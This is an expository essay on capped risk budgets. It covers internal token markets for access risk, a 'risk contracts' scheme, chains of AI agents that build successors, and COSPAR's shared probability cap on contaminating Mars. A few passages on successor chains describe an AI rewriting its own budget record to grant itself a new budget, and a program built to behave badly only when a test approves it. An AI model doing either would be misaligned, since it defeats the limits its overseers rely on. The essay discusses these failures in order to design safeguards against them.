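The constant κ sets the size of the penalty. If α is 10 percent and κ is 1/100,000, an employee who predicts a profit of $10,000 and makes $6,000 earns a bonus of $600 minus a penalty of $160. A prediction of $6,000 would have brought no penalty. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, an employee who is unsure of the profit minimises the average penalty by stating the true expected profit.

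The penalty can also help identify people who misuse their access. An employee who buys many tokens but does little useful work with them will miss the prediction by a wide margin. Honest but incompetent employees will too, so a wide miss justifies an audit but doesn't prove misuse. Molloy and colleagues accept that a large enough payment from outside can outweigh any penalty, and the organization must then rely on detection.

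The formula can discourage ambitious work. With the same values, an employee who predicted $10,000 and makes $15,000 receives a bonus of $1,250 after the penalty. If the profit is $18,000, the bonus falls to $1,160, so the employee has a reason to stop early. The formula can also discourage uncertain projects. If profits vary around an honest prediction with a standard deviation of $8,000, the average penalty is $640. A project with an expected profit of $6,000 brings an average bonus of $600 before the penalty, so the employee would turn it down even though the organization would gain. Research into new technology often has this kind of uncertainty. A smaller κ reduces the problem but also lowers the penalty for dishonest predictions.

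None of the formulas rewards anyone for reporting risk honestly. The prediction is about profit, while the security system estimates the risk. If an employee knows that a project is riskier than the system's estimate, the low price makes the project more profitable, and the employee has no financial reason to correct the estimate. The organisation must also be able to measure each person's contribution afterwards. A bank can look at quarterly profits, but an intelligence agency would struggle to measure what one analyst gained from reading one report.

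### What the simulation found

Molloy and colleagues tested the market on simulated employees. Each employee had a queue of documents to take in a set order. Every document brought a benefit when opened and did damage only if it leaked. The simulation used each document's true risk to determine in advance whether it would leak, but set prices using estimates that were always within one standard deviation of the true risk.

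The simulated employees differed in competence, on a scale from 0 to 1. An employee's estimate of a document's benefit could fall anywhere from the true benefit multiplied by their competence to the true benefit divided by their competence. An employee with a competence of 0.5 might value a document worth $100 at anything from $50 to $200. Employees made random offers but refused any trade that they estimated would lose them money. Earlier economic experiments had found this method sufficient for an efficient market.

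The researchers compared the market with three kinds of fixed allotment. In one, every employee received the same number of tokens. In the other two, more trustworthy employees received more, either in steps like clearance levels or in proportion to their trustworthiness. All three performed badly. Employees used only about 15 percent of the permitted risk, compared with about 92 to 95 percent in the double auction and 98 to 99 percent in the benchmark auction.

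Fixed allotments can waste tokens. In a hypothetical case, two employees receive ten tokens each. The first needs a document that requires 14 tokens, and the second needs one that requires only four. Without trade, the first employee cannot get the document, and 16 of the 20 tokens go unused. With trade, the first buys four of the second's six spare tokens, and together they use 18.

The gap may be smaller in a real organization. The simulated employees had to follow their queues, so someone with a fixed allotment and too few tokens for the next document could not skip to one that required fewer. The researchers also left out allocation by managers, either on request or down through the hierarchy, because it was difficult to simulate and known to be inefficient. But JASON had proposed combining those two methods. A department head who moves tokens to whoever needs them might avoid much of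 the waste without an auction.

An allotment that leaves 85 percent of the tokens idle also causes less expected harm, so it is a failure only if the unused access would have been worth the risk. An organization could issue more tokens than its risk tolerance allows and expect many to go unused, but it would then lose the guarantee that the tokens provide.

The market worked well even when employees judged benefits poorly. It achieved 90 percent of the possible value with an average competence of about 0.42, a level at which an employee might value a $100 document at anything from $42 to $238. The simulation excluded large errors in the risk estimates, so it doesn't show how well the market would work with those. If the risk estimates are wrong, the actual harm can vary even though the number of tokens is fixed.

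The second comparison was with a simplified form of the Bell-LaPadula model, a standard formal version of the clearance system. Employees could open any document whose classification was no higher than their trust level, and nobody counted the total risk. The clearance system produced more benefit than the market but also much more harm. Its results varied more, and it was more likely to end in a net loss. The market gained more for each unit of risk.

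The large difference in scale complicates the comparison. The researchers' charts plot the clearance system's benefits on an axis that runs to 2,500 units and its harm on one that runs to 20,000. For the market, both axes end at 100. The market therefore avoided most of the harm partly by permitting far less access. A stricter clearance system, or one with a simple cap on the number of documents people could open, might also have avoided much of it. Comparing the two systems at the same total risk would have shown more clearly how much of the market's advantage came from trade.

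As documents became more dangerous, the clearance system kept sharing them until their classification exceeded almost everyone's trust level, and then access stopped. Under the market, access declined gradually as prices rose, but when the researchers set the minimum token price too high, employees bought nothing.

Another test examined a fixed limit on the risk of a single transaction. The worst losses were around 15,000 units without the limit, while the losses shown in the results with it were no more than about 2,000. The limit removed most of the extreme losses that a cap on expected harm allows, though it did not guarantee a profit. A scheme for smaller catastrophes would probably need both limits.

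Molloy and colleagues also considered a lower boundary, below which access would be free, as in an earlier IBM design called Fuzzy MLS. They did not simulate this boundary, but argued that it makes no difference if officers always issue every token that is worth its expected harm. Under a fixed cap, though, it matters because small risks add up. A million free accesses, each carrying a thousandth of a token of risk, would expose the organization to 1,000 tokens of uncounted risk.

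Molloy and colleagues could not obtain real breach data, so they drew risks, damages and benefits from chosen probability distributions and varied the settings over many runs. They did not simulate the wage formulas or any attempt to cheat. Their results show that trade can move tokens to more valuable uses when the prices are roughly right, but provide no evidence that a real organisation could get the prices right or keep its staff honest.

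### From simulation to practice

Companies have run internal markets in other scarce resources, which offer some evidence that employees can trade with one another. BP ran a small cap-and-trade scheme in which business units received tradable allotments of carbon dioxide. Molloy and colleagues cite the scheme as a precedent but give no figures for the savings. BP's units traded quantities of carbon dioxide rather than probabilities of harm, so the company could check their balances against measured or calculated emissions.

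Intel and researchers at MIT tested a market in which plant managers and sales representatives traded chip production capacity. Participants had different information about costs, demand and sales forecasts. The market achieved 86.6 percent of the possible value at first and 99 percent by the third round. This supports the claim that ordinary employees can learn to trade well within a few rounds. But mistakes with risk tokens may be harder to learn from, because an employee who buys too few for a risky action will usually see nothing go wrong, whereas a plant manager soon discovers whether promised capacity exists.

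Other designs come closer to trading risk. *MarketNet* describes a computer network in which users pay for access to resources in a special currency. Each part of the network controls its exposure to attack by setting prices and limiting its users' budgets. The budget limits how much damage an attacker can do, although it counts access to resources rather than the probability of harm. *Risk Adaptive Information Flow Based Access Control*, an IBM patent application filed in 2007 (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2011), describes how an organization can determine its overall risk tolerance and divide it among its users. IBM obtained a patent with the same title in 2017 (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2017), but a patent does not show that anybody has used the idea successfully.

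Molloy and colleagues expected banks to be the easiest place to start, because banks already have standard measures of financial risk and can observe their profits each quarter. A bank would issue tokens in line with its total risk tolerance and require traders to hand over tokens according to the risk of each deal. The researchers point to losses caused by one person's fraudulent trades, including $1.4 billion at Barings, which went bankrupt in 1995, and $7.1 billion at Société Générale. They argue that a limited supply of tokens would make unbounded fraud impossible. But this holds only for trades that the bank records and prices correctly. A trader who can hide a position or make it look safe would hand over too few tokens, or none.

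Even a well-measured internal market may conflict with the law when the risks fall on workers or customers. Regulation's *The Market for Risk* (1984) discusses American rules that kept companies from exchanging one danger for another. An employer could not allow more cotton dust in return for installing safer weaving looms, even if the old looms injured more people than the dust did. The Clean Air Act required polluters both to limit their emissions and to install specific types of control technology. A company could in principle trade its duty to limit emissions with another polluter, but not its duty to install a particular machine. Where such rules apply, a department with plenty of tokens would still have to meet every separate safety requirement, and tokens could govern only the risk that remained.

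## Transfers to agents who may break the rules

Unlike IBM's token market, *Risk Contracts* takes more from the seller's budget when the buyer might break the rules. A holder who transfers *t* to a buyer with breach probability *q* gives up *t* + *q*, because a breach counts as if it had destroyed the world. The post also states the rule another way, in which the seller gives up *t* and the buyer receives only *t* − *q*. Either way, a sale is possible only if *q* is smaller than the seller's budget.

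### Why almost nobody could sell

A budget of 5 × 10⁻¹² is 5 units, where one unit is again a one-in-a-trillion chance. Selling to a buyer with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the terms would use a million units, or 200,000 times the seller's whole budget. The seller can't solve this by first collecting other people's budgets, since those people would have to trust the seller to the same standard. Someone who met that standard and made a new promise every second would break one about every 6,300 years.

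No person or laboratory is that reliable, so the rules as written stop nearly all trade between people. A large risk budget would not help much, since even a seller who held the entire smaller cap, 7.4 in a million, could sell to only seven such buyers.

The strict rule limits risk without requiring anyone to guess what a cheat would do. If every charge covers the chance that an action either destroys the world or leads to a breach, then by Boole's inequality the chance that either happens is at most the cap.

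But this guarantee is incomplete, because the rules count the risk of a breach against a budget only when budget passes from one agent to another. They leave out the chance that the people who receive the first budgets will break the terms. If each of 7.4 billion people had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, about 7,400 would on average, before anyone had traded. A buyer is usually one of these people already, so a sale is responsible only for the change it makes to the risk. A sale could even reduce the risk, since a laboratory that cannot buy the last units it needs may run its experiment without them.

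SquirrelInHell seems to have had in mind an intelligent system that gives itself a new budget, since they described the aim in a comment as building systems that "do not hand themselves a new budget". A powerful machine that does this no longer has any limit, so counting its breach as the end of the world is not much of an exaggeration, although it would be an enormous one for a person who overspends by a trillionth.

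### Charging for the extra danger

A milder rule would charge the seller *q* × *h*, where *h* is the extra probability of catastrophe that a breach would cause. The strict rule is the special case where *h* = 1. If the estimates are right, the milder rule still keeps the chance of catastrophe within the cap, but it no longer limits the number of breaches.

| Breach probability | Extra risk from a breach | Strict charge, in units | Milder charge, in units |
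|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10⁻⁹ | 10 billion | 10 |
| 1 percent | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻³ | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁹ | 1 million | 0.001 |

A buyer with a 1 percent breach probability is quite trustworthy by ordinary standards, but if a breach would add a risk of 10⁻⁹, the charge is 10⁻¹¹, twice the seller's budget. Such a buyer can get something only if a breach would add less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The milder rule therefore permits trade only with partners who are very reliable or could do little damage, and many laboratories that want to buy risk budget would be neither.

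The same arithmetic poses a problem for the whole scheme when applied to the first distribution of budgets. If each of 7.4 billion people had a 1 percent probability of a breach, and each breach added 10⁻⁹ to the risk, the expected breaches would add up to a risk of 7.4 percent, twice the cap implied by giving each person 5 units.

The extra risk is also hard to estimate, because rare cases can dominate the average. Suppose 999 breaches in 1,000 are bookkeeping errors that each add 10⁻¹², while one is a reckless experiment that adds 10⁻⁶. The average is about 10⁻⁹, and almost all of it comes from the reckless experiment. A seller who looked only at typical breaches would charge about a thousandth of the right amount.

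Breaches can also do indirect harm by persuading others to stop keeping the rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that each breach has a 1-in-10,000 chance of bringing down the scheme, and that losing the scheme would add a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. This adds 10⁻⁶ to *h*, a thousand times the direct effect in the table's first row. The charge for a 1 percent breach probability then rises to about 10,000 units. Indirect harm seems to be the best argument for a charge well above the direct harm, though it doesn't justify one as high as the strict rule's.

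Neither charge depends on the amount sold, because a buyer who ignores the contract can exceed a small budget as easily as a large one. The charge therefore takes a larger share of a small trade. For example, a laboratory that wants 1,000 units might buy them from 250 people who each have 5 units, give up 1 as the charge and transfer 4. The sellers give up 250 units in total to cover the chance that the laboratory breaks the contract, but that chance adds only 1 unit of risk. A central register would be more accurate if it deducted the charge once for each buyer, however many people sell to that buyer. It would also need to record who holds what, as emissions regulators already do.

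### An agent that builds its successor

The outlook is better in the post's special case, where one AI system builds another. An AI system designing its successor can put more effort into making it safe, whereas a person who wants a more reliable trading partner can only look for one. If the successor then designs another system, the original budget has to cover the whole chain.

To estimate the total safety work needed, SquirrelInHell assumed that each unit of work cuts the chance that the new agent goes wrong by a constant factor, such as one half, that the chain of agents may continue forever with no agent planning for an end, and that every agent builds exactly one successor. Each agent then faces the same problem as its parent with a smaller budget, so in the post every agent passes on the same fraction of its budget. SquirrelInHell concluded that the total work grows with the square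 of the number of generations.

The post does not work this out in detail, but the steps are short. Let *b* be the first agent's budget. It sets aside half to pay for its child's breach probability and gives the child the other half, and each descendant does the same. The charge for the child in generation *k* is then

*b*/2ᵏ.

Suppose that a child built without any safety work is certain to break the terms, and that each unit of work halves this probability. After *w* units the breach probability is 1/2ʷ, and the parent must bring it down to *b*/2ᵏ. The work for generation *k* is therefore

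log₂(1/*b*) + *k*,

which is one unit more than for the generation before. Over *N* generations the total is

*N* log₂(1/*b*) + *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of *N*. With *b* = 5 × 10⁻¹², log₂(1/*b*) is about 37.5, so the first child takes 38.5 units of work and the tenth takes 47.5. Ten generations take about 430 units in total.

Only 55 of these units come from the squared term. The rest are needed because the starting budget is very small, and the squared term doesn't become the larger one until about the 75th generation. Even then, the growth may not be much of a burden. If each agent works 10 percent faster than its parent, building the tenth child takes about half as long as building the first. The estimate assumes, however, that a unit of work remains equally effective when the child is smarter than the agent checking it.

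In this example, agents spend their budgets only on their children's possible breaches. If each agent also reserved a quarter of its budget for its own dangerous actions, every child would need one more unit of work, for a total of 440 units for the ten. But the budget for such actions shrinks quickly. An agent in the tenth generation receives less than a thousandth of the original budget, although it may be able to do far more than the first agent.

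### Why the work need not grow with the square

Total work grows as the square of *N* when a fixed fraction of the budget is passed on each time, but other ways of dividing the budget also never use it up. The numbers 1/*k*², for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, add up to π²/6, so charges of 6*b*/(π²*k*²) add up to exactly *b*. These charges fall much more slowly than charges that halve each time. The hundredth is about 1/16,000 of the budget, compared with less than one part in 10³⁰ under halving. Because work depends on the logarithm of the charge, the work for each charge rises by only two units whenever *k* doubles, and total work grows roughly as *N* log *N*.

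*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this series for a closely related problem. Its system repeatedly proposes changes to itself and adopts a change only if a statistical test indicates an improvement. Each test may be wrong, so the tests share a total error budget δ. The paper also gives a simpler division, δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)], whose terms add up to δ. By Boole's inequality, the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement is then at most δ, even if the system keeps proposing changes forever.

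Without such a budget, errors accumulate quickly. One version of the simulation ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes to a numerical program. In 76.5 percent of the sequences, a short screening test used alone let through at least one change that was not an improvement.

The tests are also an example of work that grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Suppose the whole sequence has an error budget of 5 percent, and the system should detect an improvement of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 at least 90 percent of the time. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 2,400 paired comparisons are enough for the first attempt, 3,700 for the tenth and 5,000 for the hundredth. For an improvement of 0.01, each figure is a hundred times as large. A long chain may come to need far more comparisons because later improvements are smaller, rather than because its error budget is nearly exhausted.

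For risk contracts, the simpler division has a convenient form. The first agent sets aside half of what it holds, the second a third of what it receives, the third a quarter, and so on. If the agents knew in advance how long the chain would be, equal charges would cost the least work of all. The totals for a starting budget of 5 × 10⁻¹² are:

| Generations | Half set aside each time | Charges of *b*/[*k*(*k* + 1)] | Equal charges, length known |
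|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 430 | 422 | 409 |
| 100 | 8,800 | 4,800 | 4,400 |
| 1,000 | 538,000 | 54,600 | 47,500 |

The choice hardly matters for ten generations, but for a thousand, setting aside half each time takes almost ten times as much work as the slower series. No schedule gives a lower total than equal charges, so the total can't go much below *N* log *N* under the halving assumption.

To use the slower series, an agent must know its place in the chain or be able to work it out from the original budget and what is left. An agent without this information might reasonably assume it is first and set aside half. If every agent does this, the work grows with the square again. The cap still holds, because an agent can pass on or use up only what it has received.

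A mistake about position in the sequence is more dangerous in a system that calculates each allowance from δ and *k* than in one that passes on a balance. If the system restarts and counts from 1 again, it permits another total error of δ. Wu and colleagues therefore require the count to survive a restart and to include failed attempts. They also put the tests and the budget record in a protected layer that no proposed change may rewrite. An agent that could edit this record could give itself a new budget, which is the breach SquirrelInHell wanted to prevent.

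### More than one child

The post leaves out branching, which matters much more than the choice of series. Suppose every agent builds two successors, sets aside a quarter of its budget for each one's possible breaches, and gives each another quarter to use. After ten generations the first agent has 2,046 descendants, which took about 114,000 units of work to build, compared with 430 for the single chain.

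Most of the increase comes from the number of agents. The average per descendant is about 56 units, compared with 43 in the chain. But budgets shrink faster, falling to a quarter in each generation. An agent in the tenth generation receives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, a millionth of the original amount. An agent that doesn't know how many children it will build faces the chain's problem again within one generation, and it could use the same slowly falling series for its children.

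If a million exact copies of a program would break the terms only because of a flaw they all share, the builder needs to pay for that flaw only once, as with the hundred laboratories that relied on one safety argument. The builder must still divide the budget for dangerous actions among the copies, and loses the saving if the copies learn different things after they start work.

### Trusting a successor that nobody can fully predict

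The chain resembles a problem in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized reasoning agents. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) ask when an agent would approve building a very similar agent, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Their agents act on formal proofs. An agent cannot check every future action of its successor, so it wants a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true.

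In the simplest case, where a successor has the same axioms as the agent, Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, prevents the agent from proving in general that the successor reasons soundly. A consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. The agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but each later successor must be weaker still, so the chain loses proving power in every generation, much as a chain of risk contracts loses budget.

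Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this. According to Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), they constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's proving power falls below a chosen level. A risk budget cannot have such a floor, because any fixed charge, repeated forever, would exceed every cap. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes a setting in which such agents can approve similar successors if they can prove certain convenient facts about their environment.

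A successor may also be smarter than its builder. The builder then can't predict the successor's every move, since that would require being as capable, so it has to judge the successor's reasoning in the abstract. Fallenstein and Soares call this "Vingean reflection" in a technical report introduced in *New report* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent may not fully understand its own goals, so it can give even a willing successor the wrong instructions. A breach probability has to include these unintentional failures.

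Under a risk contract, the parent needs only a low enough probability that the child will break the terms, rather than proof that it won't, and it can refuse to build any child it is unsure about. The option to refuse matters because *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no test which always finishes can approve every improvement to a program and reject everything else. The proof constructs a program that runs the test on itself, then behaves badly if the test approves it and well if the test rejects it.

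Moser and colleagues show that no test, even a randomized one, can keep its rates of approving bad programs and rejecting good ones at or below one third for every possible program. More safety work therefore cannot keep halving both errors for all possible children. It might still halve the chance of approving a bad child if the parent considers only a restricted class of designs or rejects many good ones. The risk contract remains possible, but the chain may contain fewer or less capable successors than its builder wanted.

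Moser and colleagues also construct a sequence of updates in which, at each step, a limited test shows improvement while true performance falls. In a chain of risk contracts, a parent's tests therefore need to measure whether the child will keep the terms, rather than something that only correlated with keeping them in earlier generations.

The comparison with successor trust applies only to agents that build other agents. Research on tiling is about how a goal can survive from one generation to the next, whereas a risk contract passes on a limit and lets the agents have different goals. A laboratory that sells risk budget to a rival did not design the rival, cannot inspect its reasoning and may not share any of its aims. The laboratory cannot make the rival safer as a builder could, so it depends on inspections, penalties and the buyer's reputation, none of which brings the probability of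 a breach anywhere near 5 × 10⁻¹².

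## The probability budget for contaminating Mars, 1964 to 1984

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals of this kind in the 1960s, when both were sending spacecraft to Mars. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific organization, nevertheless set a small limit on the total probability that microbes from Earth would contaminate the planet, and gave each country a share of it. Contamination could be irreversible. If microbes from a spacecraft multiplied on Mars, scientists might mistake them for Martian life or never learn what had lived there before.

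### From a ban to a shared cap

In October 1959, NASA's director of space flight programs ordered staff to sterilize any payload that might hit another celestial body, according to *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer, 2011), a history published by NASA. Taken strictly, the order meant that not one microbe could remain. But conditions harsh enough to kill every microbe could also ruin the equipment, and even hospital sterilization leaves some alive. NASA therefore turned to limits on the probability of contamination.

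The first figure was based on what engineers could achieve. In 1962 L. D. Jaffe of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimated that the best methods could lower the chance of a microbe surviving on a lander to 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and a NASA conference adopted this as its goal. In 1964 COSPAR used the same figure as the maximum chance that a lander could carry a living organism. It also limited the chance of an unsterilized flyby craft or orbiter accidentally hitting the planet to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

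These limits applied to each spacecraft, so the total risk could grow with every launch. In 1966 a COSPAR subcommittee recommended a cap on the total risk to a planet, like the cap in risk contracts, and COSPAR adopted it in 1969. The chance that a planet would be contaminated during the "period of biological exploration" was to be no more than 10⁻³.

The cap required an end date, and according to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), COSPAR set the period at 20 years, from 1968 to 1988. Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman, whose model of contamination had inspired the limits, had counted missions instead of years. They expected 60 landers and 30 flybys and orbiters. An equal split of the cap among these 90 missions would have given each about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

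### How nations and missions divided it

COSPAR split the cap among the countries that launched spacecraft. Meltzer gives the shares:

| Holder | Probability | Part of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 44% |
| Soviet Union | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 44% |
| All other nations together | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 12% |
| Total | 10⁻³ | 100% |

National shares of the budget were based on space activity rather than population. A planetary quarantine officer at NASA divided the American share among missions according to their type and the number of similar flights expected. Exotech Systems, a consulting firm, kept a record of the estimated risk from missions already flown and the allocations planned for future ones.

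Engineers could then choose how to stay within a mission's allocation. They could sterilize a lander, or keep an orbiter high enough that it would not soon fall. They could also aim a spacecraft to miss the planet by hundreds or thousands of kilometers and correct its course in steps, so that it would fly past if they lost control of it early. Departments in the earlier company example had the same freedom.

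The two Viking missions, which landed on Mars in 1976, each had an initial allocation of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵. After several Mariner spacecraft had visited Mars successfully, the officer raised the combined allocation by 39 percent, to 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the Mariners had shown that earlier risk estimates were too high, or had freed a reserve for repeat missions, the total risk could still have stayed within the cap. But if NASA was restoring the risk allocated to the Mariners because they had caused no harm, it was refilling the budget in the way SquirrelInHell rejected, and the chance of contamination over the whole period could exceed the American share.

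### Shares that nobody traded

The increase for Viking reallocated probability within one agency. Neither Meltzer nor the National Research Council mentions any nation selling, lending or giving a share to another. *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models* (Harrison and North, 1973) describes a chain of decisions from COSPAR to the quarantine officer to NASA's contractors, with no step at which countries could exchange anything. The shares therefore never had a price, and the case provides no evidence about whether rivals would sell risk to each other or whether trade would lower the cost of safety.

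The United States might have had unused allocation to sell. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* estimates the probability of contamination at 6 × 10⁻⁶ for each Viking lander, so the two landers together would have used only 6 percent of the Viking allocation. A buyer could have saved money by sterilizing less, since sterilization was expensive. Bob Polutchko, a manager in the Viking program, recalled that the requirements made every component a new development, down to the resistors. But neither superpower had much reason to help the other reach Mars first.

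The case is more informative about whether rivals will accept a common limit without an enforcer. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges countries to avoid harmful contamination, but COSPAR's guidance is voluntary. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) finds that countries nevertheless used this guidance for five decades without serious disputes over compliance.

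Conditions were unusually favorable. According to the same report, few countries flew such missions, one of them led the field, and no private company was involved. NASA held one of the largest shares, and its science and policy were also the basis for practically all of COSPAR's guidelines.

The absence of disputes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a country that exceeded its share of the budget might have gone undetected. Steg and Cornell, in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars* (1969), left the Soviet program out of their calculations because they had to presume a lack of information about its plans and accomplishments.

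### The formula and its weakest factor

To charge a mission against its allocation, analysts multiplied six factors:

P꜀ = N₀ × R × Pₛ × Pᵢ × Pᵣ × P𝗀

P꜀ is the probability that the mission contaminates the planet. The National Research Council defines the others as follows:

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N₀ | Number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilization |
| R | Fraction that remains after sterilization |
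| Pₛ | Chance that an organism survives the flight and the entry |
| Pᵢ | Chance that the spacecraft hits the surface |
| Pᵣ | Chance that an organism escapes from the spacecraft into the environment |
| P𝗀 | Chance that an organism from Earth then grows and reproduces on Mars |

The product is the average number of organisms that go on to multiply, so it approximates a probability only when it is small.

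Engineers could investigate most of these factors by experiment. In one program, they injected a known number of microbes into rocket engines, fired the engines 22 times into a test chamber, and counted the survivors. Another program used a machine that shot tiny particles at microbe-covered spacecraft materials to imitate micrometeoroid impacts. The results could still be rough. Estimates of the total number of organisms in a lander like Viking's ranged from 100,000 to 1 billion, a difference large enough to change the required sterilization time by more than 20 hours.

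No experiment could settle the growth probability, because scientists knew too little about Mars. Estimates of it varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. The next table shows the effect of a much smaller disagreement, with every factor after sterilization except growth set to 1. A clean but unsterilized Viking lander has a count of 3 × 10⁵, and a sterilized one has a count of 30.

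| Growth probability | Risk with 3 × 10⁵ organisms | Risk with 30 organisms | Organisms the US share would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 440 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.003 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 44,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.4 million |

With a growth probability of 10⁻⁶, one unsterilized lander would use almost 700 times the whole American share, but with 10⁻¹⁰ it would use only 7 percent. The people who chose the growth probability therefore had more influence over what countries could send to Mars than those who negotiated the shares.

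NASA chose 10⁻⁶ for Viking. A 1978 committee review, which the National Academies later reprinted, describes this value as a thousand times more favorable to growth than a review committee's best estimate, but a hundred times below the extreme upper limit. With this value, NASA had to heat-sterilize the whole lander but not the orbiter.

An unknown factor need not prevent trade if it is the same for everyone. Two countries landing in similar places, where an organism would have had the same chance of growing, could have exchanged rights to carry organisms without agreeing on that chance. They would not have known how much risk the total permitted. The exchange would not have worked between dissimilar places. The 1978 committee put the growth probability at 10⁻⁷ for the polar caps and below 10⁻¹⁰ for the surface elsewhere, so an organism landing on the ice would have used at least a thousand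 times as much of the risk budget.

### Many microbes on one planet

Harrison and North, working for NASA at the Stanford Research Institute, found another problem in the multiplication itself. The formula assumes that each microbe's fate is independent of the others', although they all depend on the same conditions on Mars. Suppose scientists give a probability of 10⁻⁴ that Mars is so hospitable that every microbe from Earth would survive, and otherwise it is so hostile that none could. If a lander releases 1,000 organisms, the formula gives a risk of 0.1. The true risk is 10⁻⁴, because either all of them survive or none do.

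This overcounting arises whenever many risks have a common cause. It errs on the safe side, but it also exaggerates the value of partial sterilization. In this extreme case, Mars would be no safer until the last organism was removed, yet under the formula, reducing the number of organisms from a million to a thousand would count as a thousandfold improvement. Harrison and North thought the real situation was somewhere between this case and full independence.

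They also noticed that multiplying averages could understate the risk, because a crash might release more organisms than a soft landing and might happen far from the intended site, perhaps nearer to water. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lander has a 90 percent chance of landing softly and releasing 10 organisms, each with a growth probability of 10⁻⁹. Otherwise it crashes and releases 10,000 organisms, each with a growth probability of 10⁻⁷. Multiplying the average number of organisms by the average growth probability gives a risk of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Calculating the risk separately for each case, then adding the two in proportion to their chances, gives about 10⁻⁴, roughly nine times as much.

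They doubted that even very sophisticated people could directly judge probabilities as small as 10⁻⁴. Their remedy was to ask experts about the separate possibilities, such as where the craft lands and how hard, instead of asking for a single overall probability.

### Counting lost science

Sterilization could cost money and also limit what scientists learned about Mars. Steg and Cornell assumed that politicians would set the date of the first crewed landing, which would bring microbes to Mars anyway. Robotic missions had to finish their work before then, so if better sterilization delayed the program, some missions would never fly.

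Their model covers 30 American landers. It values all the data from the program at 100 units and sets the loss from contaminating Mars at 100 units as well. An organism that reaches the surface has a 1 percent chance of contaminating the planet, and contamination spoils all later data. If each mission is equally valuable, the expected losses are:

| Chance of a living organism aboard | Launch on time | Lose one mission to delay |
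|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| 10⁻² | 19.4 | 22.1 |
| 10⁻³ | 19.0 | 21.7 |

Engineers should accept a delay of one mission if they need it to get from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻², because the expected loss falls from 23.2 to 22.1. But if they can already reach 10⁻² without delay, losing one mission to get to 10⁻³ would raise the expected loss from 19.4 to 21.7. Most of the loss remaining at that point comes from crashes and failed instruments, which cleaning does not prevent.

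Steg and Cornell thought it most realistic that early missions would be worth more than later ones, since planners need the first results to design the rest. Delay is then so expensive that even a 10⁻¹ chance of carrying an organism is acceptable. They concluded that the COSPAR limit might be too strict if meeting it held up the program. (They gave this limit as 10⁻³, ten times looser than in the 1964 resolution.)

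The argument about the trade-off is sound. A limit on one harm can cause another that the limit does not cover, as would happen if a cap on catastrophic risk delayed a useful vaccine. But the result depends on the value chosen for contamination. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 made the acceptable chance of carrying an organism about ten times smaller. The 100 units equal the value of the American data alone, although contamination would also spoil the research of every other country and might harm Martian life. A nation that calculated this way would set too loose a limit because it left out harm to others, which is also why a laboratory takes too much risk.

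### Why COSPAR gave up the budget

After the Viking landers sent back measurements of the Martian surface, NASA asked the National Research Council to settle the growth probability. The 1978 committee reluctantly recommended a value below 10⁻¹⁰ for most of the surface, "for these purposes, and these purposes alone." It argued that the chance was exceedingly low but not zero, and that the rules required a number. The National Research Council later described the committee's figures as subjective, and no mission to Mars ever flew under them.

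NASA began looking for simpler procedures that relied less on mathematical models. It proposed a new policy to COSPAR in 1982, and COSPAR adopted it in 1984. The policy sorts missions into five categories by destination and type, each with its own precautions. Mars orbiters are in Category III, Mars landers are in Category IV, and any mission that brings material back to Earth is in Category V. The one-in-a-thousand limit was no longer the guiding criterion, so the national shares of that limit no longer had a purpose.

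By 1992 another National Research Council committee had concluded that the chance of growth was too small to matter. The National Academies report that a NASA review from the previous year had judged it probably even lower than the 1978 figures. Landers still had to be clean, but now because microbes carried from Earth, dead or alive, could confuse instruments searching for life. The committee therefore recommended Viking's sterilized level only for landers with such instruments, and the looser level for others.

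### Spores in place of probabilities

The new limits apply to the number of bacterial spores, which are dormant cells that survive harsh conditions. Technicians heat a sample to 80°C for 15 minutes, which kills most other microbes, then keep it warm in a nutrient for 72 hours and count the colonies that grow. Whether a lander passes depends on this count, which another laboratory could check. The count is a proxy, a measure that a regulator limits in place of the risk itself.

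The proxy relies on growing microbes in a laboratory, which fails to detect as many as 99 percent of those in a population, according to the National Research Council. The count also gives little information about which organisms are present or whether they could live on Mars. A spacecraft with few spores could therefore pose a greater risk than one with many, for example if it carries a hardy species that the test misses.

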